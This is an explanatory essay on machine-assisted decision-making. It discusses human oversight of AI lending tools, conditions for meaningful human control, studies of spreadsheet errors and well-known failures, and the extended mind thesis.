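# Do people who think with machines still make the decisions?

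## What does it mean to be the one who decides?

In machine-assisted decision-making, a person reaches a judgement with the help of a tool that does some of the reasoning. Examples include spreadsheets, credit scores, diagnostic software and AI agents (AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal by themselves, using software and data). People disagree about whether the person still makes the decision. Some think that tools extend human judgement and the person goes on deciding, while others think that the person comes to approve what the machine has already settled.

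Philosophers of the extended mind hold that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind. Engineers who study joint cognitive systems analyse a person and a machine as one unit, defined by what the two do together. The question has practical importance for lawmakers, who often want a person to supervise automated systems where the stakes are high. Such oversight is meaningful when the person can understand, question and change a decision, and does so when there is reason to.

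A shopkeeper asks his bank for a loan to refit his shop. The bank's software collects his account history and credit record, computes a score, compares it with a cut-off and fills in a refusal. A loan officer opens the file, sees "decline" beside the score, and signs. This example is invented, but Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study a real arrangement of this kind in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, at a financial technology firm whose loan officers decide on the basis of an AI system's recommendations. Such an arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act or approve before an automated process takes effect. The officer in the example is in the loop because no refusal leaves the bank without her signature. The law has its own tests of whether that is enough, but there is also a wider question of what would make the refusal her own decision.

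### The parts of a decision

A signature on a loan file records only the end of a decision. Before it, someone sets a goal, such as lending to people who will repay or keeping local shops open. Someone frames the options, which might include lending a smaller sum, asking for a guarantor or waiting for the spring accounts, as well as approving or refusing the loan. Someone gathers evidence, weighs it and chooses. Afterwards, someone answers for the result to the applicant, a manager or a court.

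In the shopkeeper's case, software does nearly all of this. It gathers the evidence and also weighs it, because a score is a weighted sum or something like one, with weights the officer has probably never seen. The screen has only two buttons, so a smaller loan never comes up. If the officer routinely follows the recommendation, the software in effect makes the choice too. Even the goal can shift without anyone noticing. Engineers who build a model to predict default within twelve months make that the outcome that counts, although the bank's directors might have cared about other things as well. Software can't answer for the result, however. It can write the letter of reasons, and the officer can tell the shopkeeper that the computer turned him down, but nobody can dismiss or sue a program, so the blame stays with people.

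Engineers have their own version of this list. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions that designers can automate into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Their list leaves out setting the goal and framing the problem, two of the places where the bank's software has most influence. They also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The officer's job, for example, has changed from reading accounts to reading scores.

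### Augmentation and offloading

Some early computer scientists hoped for a better division of labour between people and machines. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) expected people to set the goals and criteria, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while machines did the routine work. When he tracked his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding data, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Engelbart (1962) imagined an architect at a screen with a computer "clerk" that redraws the building as he changes it and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart counted such devices as one of four means of augmentation,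 alongside language, method and training, and he wanted to improve all four and the person trained to use them as a single system.

Engelbart's word survives in "cognitive augmentation", the use of a tool to increase what a person can remember, calculate, notice or work out. Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task, such as remembering or calculating, to something outside the head. One act can be both, as when Engelbart's architect offloads the geometry of sunlight and notices more about his building as a result. The loan officer has offloaded the reading of accounts, and whether that augments her judgement depends on what she does with the time. Licklider used the phrase "humanly extended machines" for a disappointing outcome, in which designers meant to automate a system fully but people remain, mainly to do what proved infeasible to automate. An officer whom the bank keeps on for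 her signature is close to this position, though the obstacle to automating her job is legal or reputational rather than technical. Licklider did not think symbiosis would last for ever. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and guessed that the partnership would be useful for 15 years, though he allowed that it might be 10 or 500.

More recent writers use the word "autonomy" for what the officer stands to lose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, defines it as a capacity for self-rule, meaning that a person can set goals that fit her own values and act on them. Autonomy has two sides, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that her values and motives are her own and did not come from manipulation or deception. Agency means that she has the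 opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out her choices. Both depend on competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation. The officer's formal freedom to override a score is therefore worth little if she can no longer tell when to use it.

They argue that heavy offloading and automation bias can both weaken that competence. People who offload heavily engage less with the reasoning, while automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. In one experiment they cite, with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. They add that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people who work with AI, which makes a loss of autonomy hard to measure.

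### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a test that is easier to apply to a particular person. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and propose that a supervisor is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world", so the officer must be able to change what happens to the application. Pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an intervention that nobody in the workplace acts on, do not count. If her "approve anyway" sends the file to a manager who restores the original refusal by default, she has no causal power. If it requires her to spend twenty minutes writing a justification, she still has causal power,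 because Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real but unattractive options.

Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the decision situation. The officer should know roughly what goes into the score, where it tends to go wrong and what will follow if she overrides it. Suppose the shopkeeper's takings fell last year because the council dug up his street for four months. A score that draws on takings will reflect the fall but not its cause. An officer might learn about the roadworks by reading the accounts and ringing the shop, but not from the score alone. Professionals can also miss flaws in the tool itself. In a study of hiring and lending decisions, EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, found that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI system's advice whether or not its makers had programmed it for fairness. People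 who see a machine's output before forming their own view tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it, so some researchers suggest withholding the output until they have formed one.

The third condition, self-control, requires that the officer be able to choose any course open to her and follow through. She can lose this ability through exhaustion, drugs, or a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An officer with ninety files a day, nearly all of them routine, might fail this condition through no fault of her own.

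She must also want to oversee the tool. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who has to pick the best candidates and guard against unfair selection, but can correct unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. The bank could create the same conflict by cutting the officer's bonus whenever a loan she approved against the tool's advice goes bad. She would then have good reason to sign refusals, since nobody finds out that a refused applicant would have repaid. Holding her accountable may make her more attentive, but if she must file a report after each override, she may let bad outputs stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study that builds on the four conditions, gives designers some of the responsibility. It suggests that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, though such work cannot stop someone with bad ones.

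All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each a given setting needs, so two careful auditors could watch the same officer and disagree about whether she meets them. They also argue, more boldly, that the first three conditions are exactly what it takes to be morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A racist who overrides an admissions system to push down applicants of colour is fully responsible but is not an effective overseer. Their claim is awkward for the bank, because it implies that an officer who lacks adequate knowledge of the score and its risks is not morally responsible for the refusal, even though her name is on it.

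### Control at a distance

That seems too kind to an officer who could have asked how the score works and never did. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give an account that can address her case because it also considers what happened before she signed. They wrote chiefly about autonomous weapons, and they deny that a person "in the loop" who only presses a button when a light comes on has control. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that process to include machines, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

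They call the first tracking. The whole decision-making system, people and devices together, must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For the facts they borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the claim that the shopkeeper can repay, and M the scoring tool. Then:

- if P were true, M would indicate P;
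- if P were false, M would not indicate P.

Both lines cover situations that have not arisen, so a good record is not enough to pass. One example in the paper is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but did so by relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A credit score that relies on postcodes could fail in the same way, with good results for a district as a whole but a bad one for a solvent shopkeeper in a poor street. The system only has to be reliable enough for its purpose, but it must follow reasons as well as facts. If the people whose policy it carries out came to think that losses from roadworks should not count against an applicant, its refusals ought to change.

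The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. Suppose the bank's modellers know that the score is unreliable for small shops but assume that officers will catch the errors, while the officers accept responsibility for refusals but overrate the score. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so the refusal falls into what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between a weapon's programmers and the commanders who use it.

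Tracing can also lead back to earlier choices. A drunk driver may be incapable of control when he crashes, but he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. If the officer decided last year to sign whatever the tool recommends, today's refusal traces back to that decision. If the bank gave her no training and concealed how the score works, the refusal traces back to her managers or the software's supplier. Users have a duty to check that a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make that check unreasonably hard.

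The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same signature. Tracking requires a system to follow human reasons, but these can be the reasons of designers or policy-makers rather than those of its operator. If the bank's credit committee understands the score well, accepts responsibility for it, and gets the lending it wants, the refusal may be under meaningful human control even though the officer controls nothing. That might satisfy a shopkeeper who only wants to know that some person is responsible for the refusal, but the officer is still not the one who decides. The committee is better described as having decided months earlier, about a whole class of applicants at once.

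### Performance, control and responsibility

People who argue about oversight often treat three questions as one: whether the person and the machine perform well together, whether the person is in control, and whether the person is responsible.

Performance is the easiest to measure. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, compare the pair with whichever member does better alone:

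gain = (pair − better member alone) / better member alone

In their made-up example, an operator diagnoses faults with an accuracy of 0.70, the AI system reaches 0.80 and the two together reach 0.92, a gain of 0.12 / 0.80, or 15 per cent, over the AI alone. If the operator stops thinking and approves every output, the pair scores 0.80 and the gain drops to zero, but accuracy is still ten points higher than when she worked alone. A manager who compares results from before and after the software was introduced will see an improvement, although the operator has stopped deciding.

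An officer with full control can also lower performance by overriding correct scores, as overconfident people sometimes do. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, argue from a case study of lending that human judgement is essential in ambiguous cases. That is a good reason to employ the officer, but it does not show that she has any control over the files she signs.

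Responsibility depends on control, though people's sense of responsibility can be mistaken, and a negligent officer may feel none. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. These feelings correspond to the two things philosophers usually require for responsibility, knowledge and causal influence. The paper advises designers that overseers need both understanding and a real ability to intervene if the aim is to prevent ethically bad outcomes, but that shortfalls in either may matter less if the aim is mainly to improve performance. A bank could perhaps accept such shortfalls if it employs the officer to catch typing errors, but not if it employs her so that it can tell the shopkeeper that a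 person considered his case.

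## How does a spreadsheet share in a decision?

Unlike the loan officer who signs a refusal without being able to see how the bank's software reached its score, a manager who decides with a spreadsheet can usually open the file and read the formulas. Spreadsheets are also very widely used. *ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018) cites an estimate of 750 million users for Microsoft Excel alone. They are therefore a good case for studying how much it helps a person to see how a machine reached its result.

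### What the grid does for thought

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each of which can hold a number, a label or a formula that computes a value from other cells. It keeps many figures in view, and when someone changes one, the program immediately recalculates everything that depends on it. Because the program does the arithmetic, people can explore a problem by asking "what if" as often as they like, with very little effort.

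Nardi and Miller, two researchers at Hewlett-Packard, studied how people without much programming training use spreadsheets (*The spreadsheet interface*, 1990). They interviewed 11 users in their homes and offices and went through the users' own spreadsheets with them. Many of the users said they began with only a general goal, such as deciding how much house they could afford, and found out what mattered while building the sheet. One finance executive, called Jeremy in the paper, had to write business plans for joint ventures with foreign companies. He had programmers to help him, but he built the sheets himself because he was learning which variables he needed to think about. Several times he thought he had finished, looked at the grid and saw that he had forgotten something.

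Jeremy was framing his problem as well as calculating the answer. Framing is part of the decision, and the loan officer, with her two buttons, never gets to do it.

### Values on top, formulas underneath

A cell normally displays its result, so someone has to select it to see the formula. To trace the inputs, she has to select those cells too, often through several layers. The users Nardi and Miller studied did this tracing with pencil and paper, and many named it as their main complaint about spreadsheets. Some programs could display all the formulas at once, but that view hid the values and cut long formulas short.

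Other assumptions appear nowhere in the grid. Some of the users attached memos to explain, for instance, that a budget was based on each department's revenue, not its headcount. Without such a memo, the knowledge can be lost. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) describes how organisers ran the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, about 37 metres short in 2026. Experienced staff had known that the spreadsheet of starting positions needed an informal correction, but after they left, their successors used the spreadsheet without correcting it.

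### A choice that turns on one cell

Suppose a manager must decide whether to spend 1,000 on a project that returns 300 at the end of each of the next four years. The returns add up to 1,200, but money that arrives later is worth less than money now, because the firm could invest the money it has now. She therefore discounts each return by a yearly rate, r, and subtracts the cost. The result is the project's net present value:

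NPV = 300/(1 + r) + 300/(1 + r)² + 300/(1 + r)³ + 300/(1 + r)⁴ − 1,000

A common rule is to approve a project if this figure is above zero. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the four returns are worth about 280, 262, 245 and 229 today, or 1,016 in all, so the project passes by 16. At 8 per cent it fails by 6, and the break-even rate is about 7.7 per cent.

In the manager's spreadsheet, the rate is in cell B1, the cost in B2 and the four returns in B3 to B6. If whoever built the sheet typed B5 instead of B6 in the formula, the formula leaves out the fourth year's return.

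| Formula | Rate in B1 | Net present value | Decision under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `=NPV(B1,B3:B6)-B2` | 7% | about +16 | approve |
| `=NPV(B1,B3:B6)-B2` | 8% | about −6 | reject |
| `=NPV(B1,B3:B5)-B2` | 7% | about −213 | reject |

In the last case, all four returns are on the screen, but the formula leaves one out. Real spreadsheets contain the same error. Barowy and colleagues give an example with six rows of weekly figures, in which the top formula adds up four weeks and the five below it leave out week 4. A reader who assumed that the majority was right would change the only correct formula.

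If the manager chose 7 per cent herself and can explain why, she made the decision and the spreadsheet did the arithmetic. She would decide better if she also typed 8 per cent into B1, since she would learn that the decision depends on a rate she may have picked out of habit. If the finance department instead fixed 8 per cent for all projects last year, its staff made the choice that settled this one, probably without having heard of it, much as the bank's credit committee settled the shopkeeper's loan. The manager still has something to decide if she can ask for an exception or question the forecast.

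Nobody chose to leave out the fourth year. The person who built the sheet caused the rejection without deciding anything about the project, and the manager decided about a three-year project that no one had proposed. This is a clear failure of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking, because the result would have been the same if the fourth year had brought in 3,000.

What the manager can do about it depends on what she receives. *Research Strategy and Scoping Survey on Spreadsheet Practices* (Grossman and Ozluk, 2008) distinguishes people who develop a spreadsheet, people who enter data in it and examine the results, and people who see only its output. If the manager has the file, she can change B1 or click on the formula, but if she has only a slide that reads "NPV: −213", all she can do is ask someone.

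The ease of asking "what if" also makes it easy to choose figures that suit a preferred conclusion. For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making* (2005), Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts in business, government and non-profit organisations. Some described analysts who tried different values for uncertain figures and settled, perhaps without realising it, on the ones that gave the conclusion they wanted. An analyst who likes the manager's project could leave the rate at 8 per cent and raise the expected return from 300 to 302 a year. The net present value would then be just above zero, and an auditor would have little reason to call 302 an error.

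### Why personal-looking spreadsheets have several authors

The sheet in the example has a single author, but Nardi and Miller (1991), in *Twinkling lights and nested loops*, found that most spreadsheets in the offices they studied were the work of more than one person. People regularly talked about how "we" had built them. The evidence is about 350 pages of interview transcripts from 11 users, most of whom were not programmers and had used spreadsheets for three to five years. Nardi and Miller had also started from the usual view of the spreadsheet as a program for one user, and changed their minds because of the interviews.

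They explain this partly by the design of the software. A beginner can learn enough in a few hours to build a simple working model, and most of the users needed fewer than ten functions. They can leave harder features, such as macros (stored sequences of commands) and elaborate charts, for somebody else to add later. Betty, the finance chief of an eight-person company, built her own sheets, and Buzz, a programmer there, occasionally added a complicated formula.

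Colleagues also use the spreadsheet to share what they know about the business. Laura, an accountant, drafted a yearly budget full of sales and cost estimates and passed it to Jeremy, her manager. He adjusted figures he thought were wrong and added a page that compared the budget with the current year. Jennifer, an accountant at another company, reduced 43 pages of spending data to one page for the board, and her finance chief told her by voicemail which columns he wanted. Nardi and Miller also describe a couple, Sally and Sam, who built a spreadsheet to compare mortgages. Sally wrote the first formulas and Sam edited them. She started playing with a chart and he made it useful. Sally later had to make an effort to remember who had done what.

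Someone who opens the finished file sees little of this history. She finds one layout and one set of totals, and can easily mistake them for one person's view. It may also be hard to find anyone who can defend the whole spreadsheet, because Buzz may not know whether the figures in his formula make business sense, and Betty may not follow the formula.

On the other hand, several authors can catch one another's mistakes. Ray, who managed a finance department, checked his staff's sheets himself. He looked for values outside a reasonable range, compared the sum of the row totals with the sum of the column totals, recalculated some figures on a calculator and read the formulas. Nardi and Miller concluded that users routinely find errors before the errors do real harm. But they relied on what users told them and did not count the errors that remained.

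### How many spreadsheets are wrong

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected counts of spreadsheet errors since the 1990s. His *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets for various tasks. They got 3.9 per cent of cells wrong on average. Professional programmers do only a little better, with errors in about 2 to 4 per cent of their lines of code.

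Small rates add up quickly. If a proportion p of formulas is wrong, then, as Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, points out, a spreadsheet with n different formulas contains at least one error with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of formulas are wrong, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one error. At Panko's rate of 3.9 per cent, the chance is 98 per cent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere, which is too simple, since some people build spreadsheets much more carefully than others.

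Audits of spreadsheets in real use also find errors in most of them, but the figures depend on what the auditors count and how thoroughly they check. Panko's table covers 85 spreadsheets, most of them from commercial audits that took several days per sheet, and 94 per cent contained errors. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) has an older table of 367 spreadsheets, in which audits found errors in only 24 per cent. The paper attributes this low figure to auditing methods that were unlikely to catch most errors. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), the accounting firm KPMG counted a spreadsheet as incorrect only if its errors would make a difference to decision makers, and still found 91 per cent of 22 spreadsheets incorrect. Two professional auditors gave Panko figures suggesting that about 5 per cent of spreadsheets had more serious "show stopper" errors.

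*Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009) challenges Panko's often-quoted average, that 5.2 per cent of formula cells are wrong. The average was based on 43 spreadsheets, 30 of them from a single source. The auditors in that source had listed "issues" in first drafts, which the developers then revised six times on average. Without those 30 spreadsheets, the rate drops to 1.3 per cent, based on only 13 spreadsheets.

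Powell and colleagues then trained auditors to follow a written procedure and gave them 50 working spreadsheets with 270,722 formulas. Errors affected 0.87 per cent of formula cells when they counted only wrong results, and 1.79 per cent when they also counted poor practices, such as typing a number into a formula that should refer to a cell. On the broader count, 94 per cent of the spreadsheets had at least one error, and on the narrower one, 86 per cent did. The worst spreadsheet had errors in 28 per cent of its formula cells.

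*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, a 2010 paper, objects that Powell and colleagues' auditors averaged only 3.25 hours per spreadsheet and may have missed errors. Powell and colleagues also say their error rates are almost certainly too low. Their auditors could not talk to the people who had built the spreadsheets, so they let a suspicious formula pass unless they were sure it was wrong. They also could not tell whether a correct spreadsheet was designed for the wrong question.

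The same team did talk to the developers of another 25 spreadsheets, from five organisations. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2007), Powell, Lawson and Baker confirmed 117 errors and corrected each one to see what changed. Forty-seven made no difference, often because the wrong cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. Most of the others changed a result by less than 10 per cent, though the largest change was more than $100 million. Nine of the spreadsheets had no errors, including all five from a small consulting firm.

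This is more reassuring than Panko's figures, up to a point, because an error of a few per cent would not change many decisions. It could change the manager's, since at a rate of 8 per cent a change of less than 1 per cent in the yearly return is enough to reverse the answer.

### Whether people catch the errors

A wrong cell does no damage if someone notices it before acting. Many of the people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed relied on this. All but one of the interviewees had come across spreadsheet errors, but only 25 of the 44 who gave a clear answer were strongly concerned about the consequences. Several of the others said that spreadsheets only inform decisions that people make, and trusted those people to notice any serious error. One financial executive described quantitative analysis as "the first 75%" of a decision.

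Almost all of them (96 per cent) used what some called a sniff test, which meant looking at the bottom line and asking whether it seemed reasonable. Most also had someone other than the developer review the spreadsheet, but only 13 per cent ran test cases, and they rarely read formulas carefully. "Formulas are only examined in depth if there's a reason," one said.

A sniff test might well catch the manager's missing year, because four returns of 300 exceed the cost by 200, and it would take a discount rate of about 19 per cent to turn that into −213. The same test is useless for telling 7 per cent from 8, because +16 and −6 both look reasonable. It can also miss large errors when the model is complicated. One analyst told Caulkins and colleagues about a mistake worth several million dollars, in which a formula pointed to a blank cell and so left out a significant part of the analysis. The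 result passed many sniff tests before the mistake was discovered by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of a presentation to the board.

People who read the formulas do better, but not as well as they expect. Panko summarises nine experiments, with over 1,000 participants, in which inspectors found an average of 60 per cent of the errors in a spreadsheet. In one study of experienced developers, the seven hardest of the 14 errors were each found by fewer than 40 per cent of participants. In another, experience made inspectors faster but no more accurate. Panko thinks people are overconfident because they remember the errors they have fixed and don't know how many are left.

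### Three failures

Thorne and Collins studied 121 incidents from an archive of "horror stories", most of which the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group had collected from public reports. The archive is useful for working out why particular errors got through, but it cannot show how common disasters are, because nobody reports the errors that colleagues catch in time.

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth falls sharply once a country's public debt passes 90 per cent of its GDP. Governments cited the finding to justify austerity. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, could not reproduce it, so he obtained the working spreadsheet. He and two colleagues found that a formula for average growth left out five countries, because it covered only rows 30 to 44 of a list that ran to row 49. Anyone with the file could have seen this by clicking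 on the cell, but few people had it, and an average doesn't show how many numbers went into it.

The slip became famous, but it explains only a small part of the dispute. Reinhart and Rogoff had published average growth of −0.1 per cent for the high-debt group, while Herndon and his colleagues calculated 2.2 per cent. Most of the gap came from each team's choices about which years of data to include and how to weight the countries. Economists could argue about those choices only after learning what they were.

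JPMorgan's faulty formula was harder to spot. In 2012 the bank lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office, in what the press called the "London Whale" affair. The office had recently adopted a new model of value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. A spreadsheet used in the calculation divided the difference between an old rate and a new one by their sum, although the modeller had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the intended formula would give 2/5, or 40 per cent, while the spreadsheet gave 2/10, or 20 per cent. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every such change and made the portfolio look safer than it was.

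A reviewer could have read that formula, but dividing by a sum does not look absurd, so she would have had to know what the modeller intended to notice the error. She would also have needed time, and according to Thorne and Collins, the bank's own inquiry described a model that staff had approved under pressure and maintained by copying and pasting, without adequate resources. The lower risk figure was also convenient, because the office had been exceeding its limit.

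In the English COVID-19 failure of 2020, a spreadsheet lost data even though no formula was wrong. Public Health England, the agency that compiled test results, loaded data from laboratories into an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows. Any rows beyond that were left out. Nearly 16,000 positive cases were missing from the daily figures over about a week, and contact tracers learned of them late.

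Nobody could have found this fault by tracing cells, because the lost cases were not in any cell. Someone could have found it by comparing the number of records the laboratories sent with the number that arrived, or by asking why a file ended exactly at its limit. Thorne and Collins recommend such checks, including whether the row count is plausible and whether the total agrees with an independent source. The transfer ran automatically, and apparently no one had built in a comparison.

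### What an open formula is worth

A tool is inspectable to the extent that a person can open it and follow how its output came from its inputs. Spreadsheets are unusually inspectable, which helped Herndon, a student, correct two eminent economists. Once he had the file, he could point to the exact cells they had left out, and they accepted the correction. If their result had come from a system that gave only a score, he could have said that his answer differed, but not where theirs went wrong.

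An inspectable tool makes what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access possible, but people still need the time and the desire to look. The error-free spreadsheets at the small consulting firm were made by highly educated staff in a company whose culture, according to Powell and colleagues, demanded excellence. The spreadsheets were well documented and easy to understand, so a colleague could check them without reconstructing the author's thinking.

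Having more than one checker also helps. If each inspector finds 60 per cent of errors and they miss errors independently, two will find 84 per cent and three about 94 per cent. Real teams will do somewhat worse, because there are some errors that nearly everyone misses. Software can do part of the checking, and Barowy and colleagues built ExceLint to find formula errors automatically. When AI tools write spreadsheets, people can still read the formulas, but Thorne and Collins warn that hidden structure is harder to inspect when users have generated the formulas without understanding them.

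Organisations do not always check the spreadsheets that matter most. Powell and colleagues saw a nearly perfect spreadsheet for scheduling doctors and nurses, where a mistake would have mattered little, and error-prone ones that a financial firm used to calculate tax bills in the billions. At least eight of the people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed described important spreadsheets that received less review than ordinary ones. Sometimes an executive had built the spreadsheet alone, sometimes it was too confidential to show to many colleagues, and sometimes the decision could not wait.

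## When does a tool become part of a person's mind?

A manager who built her own spreadsheet and chose her own discount rate will probably say that she worked out what the project was worth, although the program did all the arithmetic. Most people would treat that as a manner of speaking. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that a tool can be part of a person's mind. If this extended mind thesis is right, the manager's claim could be literally true, and some of the work that people seem to hand over to a tool is still their own thinking.

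### Turning shapes on a screen

Clark and Chalmers begin with three people who must judge whether a shape on a computer screen would fit into a socket. The first rotates the shape in her head. The second can do the same, or she can press a button that rotates it on the screen, which is faster. The third lives in the future and has a brain implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers assume that the third person is thinking when she uses the implant, just as the first person is. But the computer does the same kind of computation as the implant, and the only obvious difference is that the computer is outside the skull. That difference alone can't show that using the button isn't thinking, because the dispute is about whether thinking can happen partly outside the skull.

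The video game Tetris has such a button. Clark and Chalmers cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that a player needs about 1,000 milliseconds to turn a shape through 90 degrees mentally, but only about 300 to select the button and turn it on the screen. Players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits before they try to place it. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to help someone think. The manager performs one when she types 8 per cent into her spreadsheet to see whether the project still passes.

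Clark and Chalmers generalise from such cases to what philosophers now call the parity principle, which holds that a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it does something people would readily count as thinking had it happened in the head.

One objection to counting a tool as part of the mind is that real thinking is portable, and a person can leave her calculator at home but not her brain. Clark and Chalmers agree that reliable access matters, but they deny that only the brain provides it. An engineer who always has a slide rule on his belt can rely on it, and even the brain temporarily loses some of its abilities when a person is asleep or drunk.

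### Inga, Otto and the notebook

Someone could accept all this and still hold that beliefs are in the head. The philosopher Gertler therefore separates the claim that processing can happen outside the head from the claim that beliefs can be there too, which she considers more contentious. Clark and Chalmers defend the second claim with a story.

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

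1. People have many beliefs that they are not thinking about at the moment, such as Inga's belief about the address.
2. Stored information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding what a person thinks and does.
3. The address in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him as the address in Inga's memory plays for her.
4. The remaining differences between the two cases, including the fact that the notebook is outside Otto's body, are superficial.
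5. Therefore Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street before he looks it up, and the notebook entry is part of that belief.

A critic might say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is by looking it up. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what Otto does, just as it would be needless to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical in body and brain, who mistakenly wrote that the museum is on 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, so the difference between the two men's beliefs must lie in their notebooks.

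Most of their other replies defend the fourth premise. To the objection that Otto might lose his notebook, they reply that a surgeon might damage Inga's memory. Otto can't read the notebook in the dark, but they point out that Inga still has her beliefs when she is asleep. Looking things up is slow, but a person with a slow memory would still have beliefs. Otto also has to see the entry, whereas Inga simply remembers. They reply that if Otto and his notebook form one system, the information is moving around inside that system, and that how retrieval feels hardly matters.

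Clark and Chalmers recommend using the word "belief" so that it covers Otto, because they think this wider notion is more unified and explains more. They do not claim that the ordinary use of the word already covers him. An opponent can therefore accept every fact about Otto and still reject the recommendation.

### What the notebook has that a guidebook lacks

If notebooks can hold beliefs, it is tempting to ask whether a person believes everything on the internet. Clark and Chalmers avoid this result by listing four features of Otto's case:

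- the notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant;
- he can get at the information without difficulty;
- he automatically endorses what he reads there;
- he consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

They regard the first three as crucial and call the fourth "arguable", since a person might acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them, perhaps through subliminal perception. The further a case departs from these features, the less clearly it involves a belief. A guidebook that Otto opened once would not qualify. The internet would probably fail on several counts, but some files on a person's own computer might qualify. People can also qualify if there is enough trust and reliance between them, so someone's beliefs might be partly in her accountant.

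Nobody has shown that these are the right conditions for every kind of tool. Smart (2021), in *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind*, asks whether they merely reflect the properties of a paper notebook. He describes a real application for a headset that photographs the painting its wearer is looking at and sends the picture to an online recognition service. It then checks the keywords that come back against a machine-readable version of Wikipedia and displays the title and artist. In Smart's story, Gustav wears the headset, while Frida knows the paintings without one. They give the same answers about every picture, so Smart finds it hard to see why only Frida should get credit for knowledge. Yet Gustav has never endorsed any of the information before, so he doesn't meet the fourth condition.

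The fourth condition also makes a practical difference. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open. The fourth condition implies that he would not, because he never endorsed the entry. Without that condition, other people could apparently change his beliefs by altering his notebook. The philosopher Robert Clowes has proposed a further safeguard, epistemic possession, under which a tool belongs to a person's mind only if she can, at least to a minimal degree, inspect, monitor and revise what it holds.

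### Being part of thinking, or only a help to it

The best-known objection comes from Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who accuse Clark and Chalmers of mistaking causes of thinking for parts of it. Coffee may help the manager concentrate on her figures, but it is not part of her reasoning. In the same way, Otto's notebook could affect his thinking without being part of it. Menary (2010) makes the same distinction in *The Extended Mind*, a collection of essays named after the original paper. He contrasts the trivial claim that surroundings influence what goes on in the brain with the much bolder claim that they make up some of a person's thinking.

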